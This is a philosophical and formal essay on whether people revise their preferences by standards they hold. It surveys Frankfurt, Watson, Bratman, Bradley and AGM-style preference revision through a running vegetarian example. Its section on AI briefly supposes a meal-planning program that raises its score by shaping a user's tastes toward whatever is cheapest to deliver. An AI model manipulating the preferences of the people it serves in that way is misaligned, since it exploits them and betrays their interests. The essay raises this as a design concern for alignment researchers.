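# Do people revise their values by a rule they hold, and can that rule be formalised?

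## What does it mean to say that people revise their preferences by a rule they hold?

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she did not want it. Philosophers and economists have written about such higher-order preferences (also called "second-order preferences" or "meta-preferences") since the early 1970s, at first to understand free will and moral choice. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, took up the idea later, because a system built to serve people's preferences has to deal with changes in them. One attractive idea is that people change their values according to standards they already hold. If so, a description of a person's present values and her standards for changing them would also capture her later values, at least in outline.

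The idea that people revise their preferences by a rule they hold combines several claims, some much easier to believe than others. For example, a woman prefers lamb stew to vegetable stew and eats accordingly, but she wishes she didn't like meat because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. Five years later, the smell of lamb no longer appeals to her, and she would choose the vegetables even if no animal had to be killed for the lamb. Her preference has changed in the direction she wanted, but that doesn't settle whether she changed it by a rule.

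### Preferences and what changes them

A person prefers one thing to another when she ranks it higher, whether or not she acts on that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, so "she likes meat" is shorthand for a set of comparisons in which meat tends to rank higher. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. Under that definition, a meat-eater's preferences are a summary of what she orders. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, argue instead that preferences are mental states that cause choices, since talk of preferences could not explain behaviour if it merely redescribed it. Revising preferences by a rule one holds requires something like their view, because a person who orders lamb every night may wish to be different,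 and a list of her orders would not show that wish.

Not every change in a ranking is a change of values. In the story, the meat-eater learned nothing new about lamb. If she had dropped it because she learned it was bad for her heart, her preference for health would have stayed the same, and only a preference derived from it would have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call the underlying kind "fundamental" and illustrate the derived kind with two lottery tickets: a person is indifferent between them until she learns that the left one has won. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit and fashion can all be explained by changes of information (more exactly, of prices and income) while tastes stay fixed. If every change in preference could be explained this way, there would be little revision of values left to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives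 reasons to doubt that: appetites shift with hormones and age, children lose interest in their favourite games, and the idea of self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change.

The same list includes imitation, parental influence, habit and blood sugar, which all shift preferences but are not standards that a person holds. A standard therefore does not seem to lie behind every change.

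She might instead eat lamb happily at her parents' table and find it distasteful at home, going back and forth for years. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on how economists might model such people, distinguishes this kind of conflict among several preferences from the evolution of a single one. Only the evolution of a preference counts as revision here.

### Preferring to prefer

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Ted Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in the handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act. A vegetarian cook who wants to crave lamb so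 that she can season it better, but doesn't want the craving to lead her to eat it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and has a second-order volition not to be moved by that desire, but he acts on it anyway. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast him with dogs and small children, whom Frankfurt calls "wantons" because they lack second-order volitions. For Frankfurt, free will consists in bringing the desires one acts on into line with one's second-order volitions. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a page of teaching notes, gives an almost mathematical version, in which a person's will is free to the extent that her effective desires are a partial function of her second-order volitions. Critics soon asked what gives the higher desire its authority, and whether it needs a still higher desire to support it.

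Three years after Frankfurt, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey carried the idea over to preferences in "Preference among Preferences", an article in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). His step is small and useful. That someone prefers lamb to vegetables is itself a state of affairs, which might or might not obtain, so a person can rank it like any other. Write *L* for eating lamb, *V* for eating vegetables and ≻ for "she prefers the left to the right". The meat-eater's condition is

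*L* ≻ *V*, and yet (*V* ≻ *L*) ≻ (*L* ≻ *V*).

She prefers lamb, and she prefers preferring vegetables. The two rankings have different objects, so she is not contradicting herself.

The economist Amartya Sen worked with rankings of whole preference rankings in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) and *Rational Fools* (1977). When there are more than two dishes, such a ranking can express more than a single comparison between two attitudes to lamb. Adding fish (*F*) gives six strict orders of the three dishes. The meat-eater now has *L* ≻ *F* ≻ *V*. She may hold that *V* ≻ *F* ≻ *L* would be the best order to have, and that *F* ≻ *V* ≻ *L* would still be better than her present one.

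Sen argued against economists' use of a single preference ordering to represent a person's choices, welfare and moral judgement. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of slaughter makes the meat-eater ill, she acts from sympathy when she abstains, because abstaining serves her own welfare. She has a commitment if the thought leaves her no worse off but she believes that slaughter is wrong and is ready to act on that belief. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) concludes that a person may pick the vegetarian dish without preferring it, because she prefers the state of the world in which she picks it.

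In these founding statements, Frankfurt was concerned with which desire wins at a given moment, Jeffrey with what a person can coherently rank, and Sen with how she can choose against her own liking. None of them offers a theory of how preferences change. A meat-eater who orders the vegetables while still wanting the meat has not yet revised her preference. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) makes the link to change explicit, arguing that second-order preferences bear on the evaluation of actions only where those actions help to change or maintain first-order preferences. On this view, the meat-eater's wish gives her a reason to refuse lamb tonight only so far as refusing it weakens her taste for meat.

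### The claim as a procedure

To state the claim about change exactly, let *P*ₜ stand for a person's preferences at time *t*, and *E*ₜ for whatever new input reaches her then, such as an argument, a meal or an illness. Let *C* be her revision criterion, a standard she holds by which some changes to her preferences count as better than others. The claim is that there is a revision procedure *R* such that

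*P*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*P*ₜ, *C*, *E*ₜ).

A higher-order preference like the meat-eater's is the simplest kind of criterion, but criteria can also concern how a preference changes. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preferences about which preferences to have from "preference-change preferences", which are about how preferences form. The meat-eater might welcome losing her taste for lamb through reading and cooking but object to losing it through subliminal advertising, even though both would leave her with the same preference ranking.

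A new preference usually isn't enough to determine a person's revised ranking without some further criterion. If someone comes to prefer vegetables to lamb, for example, fish could still rank above or below lamb. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes this gap in formal models of preference change.

The idea that people revise their preferences by a rule they hold contains three separate claims. The first, *existence*, is that people have revision criteria at all. In its modest form this is hard to deny, since most people can name a taste they would rather not have, though Frankfurt's wantons are exceptions. It is harder to say what counts as having a criterion. A comment on *Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong forum post about the psychologist Keith Stanovich, raises the problem of telling a real second-order preference from a mere belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. Similarly, a meat-eater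 may sincerely report that she would rather not enjoy lamb, but her report may reflect only what her friends admire.

*Governance* is the claim that the changes happen because they satisfy criteria the person holds. The meat-eater's story so far leaves this open. In one version, she spends two years learning to cook beans properly and avoiding restaurants that smell of roasting, and the old taste fades as she intended. In another, a bad stomach illness after a lamb dinner puts her off meat for good. She ends up with the same ranking and is equally pleased with it, but her wish played no part in the change. Frankfurt called this sort of agreement between what a person wants and what she wants to want "only a happy chance". A rough test is to ask whether the change would have happened if she had held the opposite criterion and everything else had been the same. In the second version it would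 have, because the illness would have put her off meat either way.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts even the first version. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he describes a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras on his firm's cars because liking them helps him sell. When the salesman loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to like them and declines to act on the liking. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. The case is a good argument against preferences that people adopt for some outside purpose, but it has less force against the meat-eater. Her reason for wanting the new taste does not lapse as the salesman's did, and remembering the two years gives her no reason to disown the taste.

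*Completeness* is the claim that one formal procedure covers all the changes. The weaker version allows each person her own *R*. The stronger version, which is more useful for a general theory, has a single *R* for everybody, with all the differences between people represented by *P*, *C* and *E*. Neither governance nor completeness implies the other. A criterion might govern some of a person's changes while hormones and habit cause the rest. And a perfect physical simulation of the meat-eater's brain would be a procedure that returned every later preference she had, even if her wish never made a difference to them.

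### A rule that excludes nothing

"Lawful" revision must mean more than that some function fits, because some function fits any history of preferences. Suppose a person re-ranks her dinners each January by rolling a die. We can list the order she had in each year and make the criterion that the best order in any year is the one listed for it. Every change she made satisfies that criterion, and a list of this kind can be made for anyone. If the criterion may be chosen after the fact, the claim that people follow one would be true however they revised their preferences, so we learn nothing from it about how they do.

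A criterion that she fixes beforehand is different because she can fail to follow it. Suppose the meat-eater starts from *L* ≻ *F* ≻ *V* and reconsiders once a year for four years. With six orders available each time, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible histories. If she commits beforehand to the standard that lamb may fall in her ranking but never rise, 240 of these histories comply. The standard excludes the other 1,056, and if her actual history is one of those, she did not revise by it. On this picture, lawfulness is a matter of degree and depends on how much a rule forbids. Her standard forbids most histories but is still far from a full procedure, which would have to return a single order each year.

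The claim can also become trivial through the input or the definition of "revision". If *E*ₜ may include "her hormones changed in such a way that she came to dislike lamb", then *R* can copy the result from the input, and *C* makes no difference. Or someone might count only changes that meet the criterion as revisions and call the rest accidents that befell the person. Governance is then true by definition, and completeness covers only the changes that happened to comply.

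Requiring that a person hold the criterion rules out one that merely lists their future rankings, since nobody holds a criterion in that form. But few people can state their criteria, so a defender of the claim that people revise their preferences by a rule they hold will want to allow for tacit ones. A theorist then has to reconstruct the tacit criterion from the changes it is meant to explain, and can again choose one to fit them afterwards. Independent evidence of the criterion from before the change therefore matters more to the claim than how well the criterion fits the change.

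### Description, norm and model

The sentence "she revises her preferences by her own standard" can describe how the woman changes her preferences, or it can express a norm, that she *ought* to revise them that way. If a stomach illness changes one of her preferences, the description may be false of that change. But the illness would not refute the norm, and neither would a lifetime of failing to follow it. Some philosophers hold that first-order preferences are open to criticism when they fail to comply with second-order ones. Strohmaier and Messerli likewise treat how preferences change and how they should change as separate questions.

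It can also be an as-if account, a model that fits a person's choices without any claim that its parts exist in her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one can reconstruct preferences this way from the behaviour of machines, plants and institutions, which have no states of mind to describe. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) takes this approach to higher-order preferences. It treats a person as liking a preference if she prefers behaving as though she held it, and gives axioms that pick out her ideal ranking of outcomes. Such a model can be exact and useful, but fitting the meat-eater's restaurant orders does not show that she holds the ideal, let alone that the ideal changed her. Sen thought that choices alone could not supply the evidence for commitment, and that one would need other sources, such as introspection and discussion.

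### Why it matters for AI

Alignment researchers have a practical reason to care which of these claims is true. Franklin and colleagues point out that recommender systems, which choose what to show a user next, both learn from users' behaviour and change it, and that the changed behaviour in turn affects users' preferences. They consider any attempt to build AI that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences futile if it ignores that AI can change those preferences.

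A program built to plan the meat-eater's meals around her current preferences would order lamb. If it also influences what she comes to like, it could score well by deepening her taste for whatever is cheapest to deliver. To avoid that, it needs information about which changes to her preferences she would count as improvements, and which ways of bringing them about she would accept. It also could not simply follow her wish to have different preferences and cancel the lamb. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order one, and hers may be weak.

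Such a program could be of some use with existence alone, because it could consult her criterion before influencing her, even if most of her past changes had been accidents. Its designers need governance if they want to predict what she will come to value without their influence. They need completeness only for the most ambitious plan, which is to write down her values once, with the rule for changing them, and let the program work out the rest.

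## If a higher preference judges the lower ones, what judges the higher?

The meat-eater's wish not to like lamb seems to outrank her liking for it. She might say that she really cares about the wish, and that the liking is only an appetite. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced such wishes to people's ability to watch their own minds as if from a distance, approve or disapprove of what they find, and want to be different. He called some of the resulting desires "supervisory". But the meat-eater can examine her supervisory desires too. She may notice how strongly she disapproves of meat and wonder whether she wants to be a person who disapproves of her mother's cooking. If her liking for lamb needs the backing of a second desire, it is hard to see why the second doesn't need the backing of a third.

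### How the regress works

A preference has authority, in the sense that matters here, if it has a claim to settle what a person should want or do. That is different from its power to move her, since a craving can be very strong and have no authority at all. Suppose that a preference has authority exactly when a preference one level up endorses it and has authority itself. Suppose also that every preference with another above it does get that endorsement. Writing *A*ₙ for "the preference at level *n* has authority", we get

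*A*ₙ if and only if *A*ₙ₊₁.

If the meat-eater has three levels of preference, nothing stands above the third, so it has no authority, and therefore neither do the second and first. The same argument works for any finite number of levels. With endless levels, the formula holds whether every level has authority or none does. Arranging the preferences in a circle, so that the first endorses the last, leaves the same two possibilities (a preference that endorses itself is the smallest such circle). Anyone who thinks that higher preferences do have authority therefore needs a source for it other than endorsement.

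*Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless* (van Capelleveen, 2022) describes a similar regress for people who are unsure how to choose rationally. Someone who doubts which rule of choice to follow can consult a second-order rule, such as "follow the rule you find most plausible", but she may doubt that rule too. If she stops there, she has taken account of her doubts about the first-order rules but ignored her doubts about the second-order one. If she keeps consulting higher-order rules, she may never get an answer. Van Capelleveen constructs a case in which the rules at every order disagree, so the whole infinite hierarchy doesn't settle whether any given option is permissible, although the person choosing can be certain that at least one is.

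With preferences, the problem becomes practical when second-order desires conflict. Peter Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, describes a person who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person". The meat-eater could have a milder version of this conflict if she wants to lose her taste for lamb because of the killing but also wants to keep it because it ties her to her family. A third-order desire might settle the matter, but her third-order desires could conflict too.

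### Valuing as something other than desiring

Frankfurt recognised in 1971 that the series of orders has no natural end, but he argued that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. The philosopher Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that this is only an arbitrary refusal to consider higher orders. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves "simply desires", so bringing them into a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special standing. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and she would then be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, but at the second order instead of the first.

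Watson's own view distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, which means thinking it good, and does not derive authority from a preference's place in the hierarchy. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. The difference lies in the source of the want. The want to eat, for instance, can come from hunger or from a judgement that eating is worthwhile. Valuing something also involves wanting it to some degree, which is how values move people to act, but appetites arise and persist regardless of what a person judges to be good.

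He also thinks that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing before they ask, if they ever do, which of their desires they want to act on. This fits the meat-eater, whose wish to lose her taste for lamb followed from her thought that it is wrong to kill animals for food. If Watson is right, her revision criterion is fundamentally a ranking of things she could do or bring about, and her ranking of her own possible preferences derives from it. Some criteria do concern appetites directly, though. Watson mentions that people may feel uncomfortable at the idea of living on tasteless capsules and never getting hungry, because they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it.

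On this account, values stop the regress because the judgement that killing is wrong does not depend on a desire to make that judgement. The meat-eater can still ask whether the judgement is correct, but she can reject it only on the basis of other values she keeps. Watson argues that nobody can set aside all her values at once and still have a point of view from which to act. This explains why she must have some standpoint, but gives no reason to think hers is a good one. Watson also accepts that a standpoint may contain conflicts the person cannot resolve.

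Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would articulate, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. This comes close to such a criterion in written form, which someone could apply by asking her when she is calm. But Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have such articulate conceptions, and some attitudes only look like values. A person brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson classes her aversion with the appetites. The meat-eater's conviction could be of the same sort if she absorbed it from her friends.

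Watson's answer depends on valuing being different in kind from desiring. David Lewis identified what we value with what we desire to desire, and the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes point out that on this view Watson's account converges with Frankfurt's. The regress then returns. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson also conceded that a person can stand behind an action she does not judge to be best, as when she throws herself into something thrilling with no sense of being at odds with herself.

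### Deciding, and being satisfied

Frankfurt answered Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces this reply and the one that replaced it. Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", but he denied that stopping at some higher preference has to be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a calculation, where further checks are pointless once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, a person can decide in favour of a desire when she finds no conflict about it and expects none from further reflection. The decision makes the desire fully hers, so any rival desire that survives is in conflict with her.

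The comparison does show that stopping can be reasonable. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone works it out, and getting the same result repeatedly is evidence of that answer. When the meat-eater finds that she approves of her own disapproval of meat, it is less clear what the agreement is evidence of. If it is evidence about what is good, the account relies on values in Watson's sense. Frankfurt's reply does contain a rule that could be written down, which is to stop reflecting when no conflict remains and none is in prospect. But this rule doesn't rank any desire above another, so a convinced vegetarian and a contented butcher can both follow it.

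David Velleman, whose criticism Peeters reports, doubts that such decisions reveal where a person stands. He discusses Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. In Velleman's reading, trying to disown the hatred made him ill, and Frankfurt prescribes something similar. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from the person, while identification leaves the person aware of it. That seems right, but Velleman also argues that people who identify with some of their motives are imagining themselves *as* those motives, and Frankfurt's answer doesn't address that. If the meat-eater's decision against lamb is mostly a flattering picture of herself, it may be a poor guide to how her tastes will change.

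By the time of *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt accepted that his earlier account of identification did not stop the regress. He now explained identification through satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which the person has no tendency to change her condition. Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency, it adds no further attitude for a higher desire to endorse, and the regress ends. In the notation for revision procedures, a satisfied person is at a fixed point, where *R* returns the preferences she already has.

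Exhaustion or a lifetime of low expectations might also leave someone with no inclination to change. Frankfurt required that satisfaction come from the person's appreciation of her own condition, which excludes sedation but perhaps not resignation. Peeters finds satisfaction too weak a test of personhood and thinks it conflicts with Frankfurt's own emphasis on persons as active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic, arguing that critics who complain of missing normative foundations have often overlooked that Frankfurt wanted to shift the discussion towards how people avoid passivity in what they care about. This is a fair reading of Frankfurt, but it makes satisfaction a psychological stopping place. One could look for it in a person but couldn't use it to tell her which of two satisfied states would be better.

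It also isn't obvious that she should want to be so undivided. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the ideal of wholeheartedness for treating inner harmony as healthy and consistency of will as the ethical ideal, and argues that this has substantial drawbacks. A meat-eater who gives up lamb and still misses it at Easter may have understood her situation well.

### Policies that hold a life together

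Michael Bratman's account starts from planning. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes that his work develops both Frankfurt's idea and Watson's. For Bratman, to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as a reason when deliberating, and then to do so. A person can decide this for a whole class of occasions by adopting what he calls a self-governing policy. The meat-eater might have a policy of giving no weight to the pleasure of eating lamb when she plans a meal. She would still want the lamb, but she would no longer count its taste as a reason to choose it.

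A policy is a general intention, and Bratman thinks intentions differ from desires in ways that matter to Watson's complaint about extra contenders. A person can have conflicting desires for years without being at fault, but conflicting intentions interfere with each other, and she is under rational pressure to make them consistent. Intentions also persist by default, so they connect what she does this week with what she planned last month. Bratman thinks self-governing policies get their authority from helping to organise her life in this way over time, which gives them a better claim than a passing appetite to represent where she stands. He adds a condition adapted from Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction: for a policy to have this authority, no other self-governing policy of hers can challenge it.

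This proposal is attractive to anyone who wants to formalise revision, because a policy already has the form of a rule and a person can often state it before the changes it is supposed to explain. However, a policy can govern which desires a person gives weight to without governing which desires she has. The meat-eater could follow hers for the rest of her life and never lose the taste for lamb. A bad policy could also play the same organising role. A miser's rule of giving no weight to other people's needs may structure forty years of his life, and Bratman's theory explains well why the rule is *his*. The theory doesn't settle whether he should keep the rule, and the stability that gives the rule its authority is, if anything, a reason to keep it.

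### Doing without a top level

Coherentists deny that any level has to be the highest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethics as typically moving back and forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles that explain and revise them. Philosophers call the state in which the two fit together reflective equilibrium. On this view, a liking for lamb could count against a principle, as well as the other way round. The regress doesn't start, because a preference gets its authority from its fit with everything else the person thinks and wants, rather than from a single preference above it.

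Suppose that the meat-eater holds three attitudes:

- It is wrong to kill animals for food.
- She ought to share her family's lamb at Easter.
- She ought never to eat an animal that it was wrong to kill.

Any two of these attitudes are compatible, but all three together are not. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of them, and depending on which she gives up, she becomes a strict vegetarian, a vegetarian with an annual exception, or someone who sees nothing wrong with lamb. One can write down the requirement of consistency and even have a computer check it, but it doesn't determine which attitude she should give up. For that she needs to know how firmly she holds each one, or which matters more, and those weights settle the outcome. She might also care more about Easter than about being consistent. Carlsmith raises a deeper version of this worry. If ethical thinking doesn't track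 any independent facts, it can become unclear why systematising one's responses is worth the effort.

One possible answer is to make the desire for unity the highest desire. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses a highest-order desire for "sufficiency and wholeness". By definition, every desire is an instance of it, including that desire itself, so there can be no higher desire and the series ends. But then the meat-eater's liking for lamb and her wish to lose it are both instances of that desire, and to choose between them she still has to judge which would leave her more whole.

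### Where people stop in fact

People still make up their minds despite these difficulties. The regress is one of authority, in which each endorsement needs another to justify it. If it were a regress of causes, a person could never change, because she would first have to complete an endless series of mental events. People do change, so whatever changes them is finite. The meat-eater might think about her diet on a walk, ask herself once whether she really wants to be so strict, get hungry and go home with the matter settled. A computer program that consults higher preferences might halt at the second level because its programmer set the limit there. Both processes stop, but stopping doesn't justify the last step in either case.

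How far people actually go in judging their preferences by higher ones is an empirical question, and alignment researchers have mostly answered it from their own impressions. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Humans are not agents* imagines someone who never wants to live past a hundred but who, every year, wants to live until the next. Armstrong argues that meta-preferences, such as which of these two preferences she would want to prevail, are often unformed or only partly formed, and depend on how someone frames the question. In his story, she adopts the advice of whichever of two philosophers she meets and never changes her mind again.

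A reader asked in the discussion why one couldn't keep appealing to still higher preferences. One reply was that most people have two levels at most. Another comment was that when people can't ignore or explain away a tension in their values, such as one between faith in markets and concern about global warming, they often settle it far more by feeling and social factors than by any principle. Both claims were opinions offered without data. One participant objected that the two-level limit didn't match introspection, and another that one can keep asking "why?" for dozens of layers. The reply was that the limit applied to preferences people have articulated.

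That narrower opinion is plausible. Someone asked why she wants to want something can usually give a reason, but she may have made it up on the spot. Armstrong's two philosophers show how easily a question meant to discover a higher preference could create one instead.

### Existence, governance and completeness

The meat-eater can have a revision criterion without having a second one that endorses it, so the regress doesn't undermine the claim that such criteria exist. Watson's argument does change what we should expect to find. Her criterion may be a set of beliefs about what is worth doing that includes few explicit preferences about preferences, and on some matters she may have no criterion until somebody asks.

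Governance is a causal claim. Her conviction about killing animals may have changed her tastes whether or not it deserved to, and only evidence about how they changed can show whether it did. The norm that she *ought* to revise by her criterion is more open to challenge, because it needs a reason why this criterion has authority. It is not enough that the criterion is higher than the preferences it judges.

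This problem weakens the completeness claim most. A procedure that covers every change has to return something even when the meat-eater's second-order desires conflict and she has nothing further to consult. If her mood and her friends then decide the outcome, her criterion plays no part in it. A designer could add a rule for such cases, for example that the longest-standing policy wins, or that she should give up whichever attitude she holds least firmly. Either rule would produce an answer, but unless she already has a view about how to settle such conflicts, that answer would rest on the designer's standard instead of hers.

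## Can revision by a higher-order preference be stated as mathematics?

Stigler and Becker give the simplest mathematical account of changing preferences, and it includes no higher-order preferences. They explain every apparent change of taste by changes in information, prices and income. They also proposed that everyone has the same deepest tastes. If they are right, the meat-eater's wish not to like meat is not needed to explain why a taste for meat appears to change.

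### Tastes that never change

Strohmaier and Messerli explain how Stigler and Becker applied the proposal even to drug addiction, where it seems implausible. The addict has always wanted euphoria, and he uses heroin to produce it. Each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce. If his demand for euphoria barely falls as this happens, he will take more and more heroin without any change of taste. Similarly, people who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s had always wanted to stand out, and shoulder pads no longer helped them do so. The same explanation could fit the meat-eater. Perhaps she always wanted good food and a clear conscience, and after two years of practice she could get both from beans.

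In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre describe how new information can reverse a person's preference without changing how she ranks complete situations. Someone wants to eat the sushi in front of her until she learns that the fish is old. Both before and after the news, she ranks eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating stale sushi. But her preference about eating depends on comparing the most plausible case of eating with the most plausible case of not eating. After the news, the most plausible case of eating is one where the sushi is stale, so her preference reverses. Lang and van der Torre treat a person who grows tired of her usual mustard as a different kind of case, in which her tastes have changed.

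A follower of Stigler and Becker could reply that she always wanted novelty and that the old mustard has stopped providing it. But one can nearly always find an underlying good of this sort. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's answer that the changes in belief one has to assume may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. They also object more directly that heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are mental states that depend on the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin changed none of the deepest ones.

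Information can also change a taste without giving a reason for the change. In another of their examples, a sociable person loses her interest in parties after reading in a letter that someone she loved has died, though she has learned nothing about parties from the letter.

### How one change of taste spreads

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, sorts models of revision by what they allow to change. In the first, only a person's information changes. The second also allows changes in her prior beliefs but keeps her fundamental desires fixed, as Stigler and Becker require. The third, called generalised conditioning, lets her fundamental desires change as well.

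An example from Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) illustrates the first model. A dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if her hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. She phones, learns which it is, and adopts the preference she already had for that case. This works only if the call affects her preferences solely through what she learns from it. Bradley notes that learning can have other effects, for instance when someone finds out what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily. Another such case would be the version of the meat-eater's story in which a stomach illness put her off lamb. The paper deals only with changes of preference that come from changes of belief, and sets changes of taste aside.

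Generalised conditioning does cover changes of taste. Let *v*(*X*) be how desirable a person finds a prospect *X*, and *v*′(*X*) how desirable she finds it afterwards. Let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one must come true, and suppose that her tastes have changed about these while her beliefs have not. In the form that Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives it, Bradley's rule is then

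*v*′(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σᵢ [*v*′(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] × *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*),

where *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) is the probability she gives to *A*ᵢ if *X* happens. Say the meat-eater comes to find a beef dinner 5 points less desirable, and thinks there is an 80% chance of beef if she visits her mother on Sunday. If nothing else has changed, the visit loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. So the rule explains why she looks forward to Sunday less, given that she likes beef less. It takes her new attitude to beef as an input and leaves the reason for it unexplained.

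The formula also doesn't determine how neighbouring preferences change. Grüne-Yanoff describes a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Bangladeshi food could now rank first, last or in the middle. When *X* is one of the three cuisines, the formula reduces to the statement that its new desirability equals its new desirability, so it can't determine her new ranking.

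Grüne-Yanoff also cites Bradley's result that, for any two states of mind, there is some set of possibilities *A*ᵢ for which generalised conditioning leads from the first to the second. The model is therefore very general, but it rules out no change from one state of mind to another unless someone fixes the possibilities beforehand, which should worry anyone looking for laws of revision.

### Borrowing from the logic of belief

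Logicians had already encountered the problem of neighbouring preferences in another form. Suppose a woman believes that the bakery opens every Monday and that today is Monday, and then finds the bakery closed. She has to give up one of the two beliefs, but she should keep unrelated ones, such as her belief that Paris is in France. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two she should give up. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such cases, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. Under AGM, she should accept the new information, stay consistent and give up no more than she must. AGM theorists write these demands as postulates, and then look for a ranking that would determine the remaining choices.

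In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson applied this approach to preferences. His model covers gaining or losing a preference, and gaining or losing an alternative to rank. When a person gains a preference, she should move to the consistent ranking that includes it and is most similar to her old one.

Take a canteen that serves beef, fish and beans, which the meat-eater ranks in that order, and suppose she comes to prefer beans to beef. Three complete rankings would fit:

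| New ranking | Old pairwise preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| beans, beef, fish | 2 of 3 |
| fish, beans, beef | 2 of 3 |
| beans, fish, beef | 3 of 3 |

Counting reversals excludes the third ranking and leaves a tie between the other two. Hansson's model can break some ties with extra information about which preferences should be given up first.

Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism on the grounds that changing one's preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past thinking, and long-term plans need some stability. These are sensible reasons for not changing more than necessary. But how much change is necessary can depend on why the first preference changed, and Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model doesn't easily accommodate this. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, whatever turned the diner against one may count against the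 other. If the meat-eater now prefers beans to beef because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food, she has the same reason to prefer beans to fish. Her standard therefore rules out the ranking fish, beans, beef, but that ranking scores as well as beans, beef, fish when we count reversals.

### A ranking of comparisons

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) replaces the count of reversals with a preference among preferences, an idea from Sen's rankings of rankings. The model has four parts.

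The first part is the initial ranking, π, which orders the alternatives without ties (here beef, then fish, then beans). The second is the new preference, *o*, which the person must accept (here beans over beef). The third is the set of direct comparisons, which are those between neighbours in the initial ranking: beef over fish, and fish over beans. The meat-eater also ranks beef over beans, but only because that follows from the other two. The last part is a ranking of the direct comparisons by how important it is to keep them.

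If she simply added *o* to π, she would prefer beef to fish, fish to beans and beans to beef, which is a circle. Instead she starts with *o* and adds whatever in π cannot be part of such a circle. Then she works down the ranking of comparisons from the most important, adding each one unless it would close a circle with what she has so far. If several are equally important, she adds all or none of them.

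In the canteen, her final ranking depends on which of the two direct comparisons ranks higher. If beef over fish ranks higher, she adds it to beans over beef and gets beans, beef, fish. She then drops fish over beans because it would create a cycle. If fish over beans ranks higher, she gets fish, beans, beef. If the two are tied, she would have to add both, which would create a cycle, so she adds neither. She is left with beans over beef and no view about where fish belongs.

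The revision still can't produce the ranking beans, fish, beef, because neither π nor *o* ranks beans over fish. Haret and Wallner exclude such results so that revision doesn't leave a person with opinions found in neither source.

### The postulates and the theorem

The procedure is one way of revising. Haret and Wallner also state four postulates that don't mention the procedure or any ranking of comparisons:

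1. The revised ranking is free of circles and includes the new preference. It contains nothing else except old direct comparisons and what follows from them together with the new preference.
2. Every old comparison that is in no conflict with the new preference survives.
3. Revising by two new preferences together yields nothing beyond what the person would get by revising by the first and simply adding the second.
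4. If she can add the second in that way without creating a circle, then revising by both together yields everything she would get that way.

The last two postulates are about making the same choice in different circumstances. Suppose the meat-eater keeps beef over fish when she comes to prefer beans to beef. Now suppose she had also come to prefer soup, which she had never ranked, to beans. The soup has no bearing on the choice she faced, so she should still keep beef over fish and end up with the ranking soup, beans, beef, fish.

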